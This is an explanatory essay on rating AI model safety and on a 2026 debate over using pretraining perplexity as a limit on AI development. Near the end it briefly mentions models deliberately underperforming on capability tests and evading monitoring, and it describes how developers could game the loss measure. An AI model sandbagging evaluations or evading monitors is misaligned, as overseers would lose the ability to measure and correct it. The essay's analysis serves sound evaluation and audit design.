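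A company can still publish a headline rating if it uses the worst category's rating. Under its first framework, OpenAI rated GPT-4o low in three of four risk categories and borderline medium in the fourth, persuasion. The model's overall rating was therefore medium, whereas an average would have been closer to low.

Setting a separate pass condition for each test increases the risk of false alarms. If a safe model has a 5% chance of failing each of six tests by bad luck, and the errors are independent, it has a 26% chance of failing at least one. The company can repeat a failed test, but it should set the rule for repeats beforehand. Otherwise, it may keep testing until the model passes.

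The opposite error, missing a dangerous model, is harder to fix. A model just below every threshold may be more dangerous than one just above a single threshold, especially if its abilities reinforce each other. For example, skill at hacking matters more in a model that can also work unsupervised for days. A company can add tests for such combinations, but only for the ones it has thought of.

Setting each threshold still involves a value judgement. A company that sets a strict limit for biology and a loose one for persuasion has decided that biology worries it more. But readers can examine that decision without first working out how much of one risk is treated as equal to a given amount of the other.

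### A public rating has several kinds of reader

A hospital choosing a chatbot may care most about privacy, and a school about harmful content. Neither needs a total score, unlike a journalist who wants to know which company is most careful overall. The AI Safety Index serves all three by printing grades for each domain beside the overall score.

The order of the components and the average matters because some readers will stop at the first figure. If a rating opens with the components and marks any failures, readers who stop early will at least know about the failures, which an average of 0.80 alone would not reveal.

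A rater can also let readers choose the weights. The OECD has done this since 2011 with its Better Life Index, a website where visitors decide how much each of eleven topics should count and see how countries compare. The site makes explicit the weights that readers would otherwise apply privately. A drawback for AI scores is that each company could advertise the weights that put it first. The rater would still need to publish default weights and show which comparisons hold when those weights change.

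### A speed limit based on one measure

In November 2026, AI companies began arguing publicly over whether one measure could support a limit on AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for developers to slow down together, which raised the question of how to measure their speed. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity and use the comparison to inform shared safety standards.

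Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. It applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI measured its models' loss on its own internal source code, and a lower loss means better predictions. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives GPT-3.5's loss as about 0.99. That corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

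A limit based on perplexity would use one measurement to represent a whole profile of abilities, though perplexity is not a composite. It has advantages in that role. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that perplexity has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A model also can't reach a perfect score on it, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

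Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, and Lorica give the figures. The capability scores combine results on many abilities.

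| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A tightening limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was the more capable model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although they were almost three years apart. Nearly all of the progress between them came from later stages of training, so a limit on loss would have missed it.

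Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make the loss look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model. Countries wanted their Doing Business scores to go up, but a company facing a limit wants its model to look less capable than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to some tokens that do occur.

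A less obvious version would also work. If one token in a hundred contained a Z and the model gave each of those tokens a probability of one in a million, they would add 0.01 × ln 1,000,000, or about 0.14, to its loss. An auditor would probably notice this trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones and think it may sometimes be unclear what counts as gaming.

Even honest developers may report figures that aren't comparable, because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 800. If one divides it into 800 tokens and the other into 1,000, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of test texts.

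The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks the shift could also make models more likely to depart from what people intend. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against using loss alone. But Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and acknowledged that perplexity leaves out later training, so the two disagree less than it may seem. Kaplan would also track a model's capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

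They would still have to decide how to combine the measures. If they used an average, a developer could offset a model's higher capability with a worse loss, which is easy to fake. Separate limits would prevent this offsetting. In the table, a capability limit of 145 would have stopped o3 but not GPT-4.5, while a loss limit between the two models' values would have done the reverse.

A single measure has one practical advantage in that competitors may agree on it sooner. Larsen and colleagues support even a simple limit on perplexity if a reasonable third party enforces it, because companies could add other limits later. They prefer other proposals, partly because developers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. If the limit ended, a company could use them all at once and quickly catch up with the earlier trend.

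More measures would also need more kinds of audit. To check the loss, auditors would have to read the training code and examine the data. To check the capability score, they would have to make sure the model was not doing badly on purpose. One way to do this would be to train it further to bring out abilities it had not shown.
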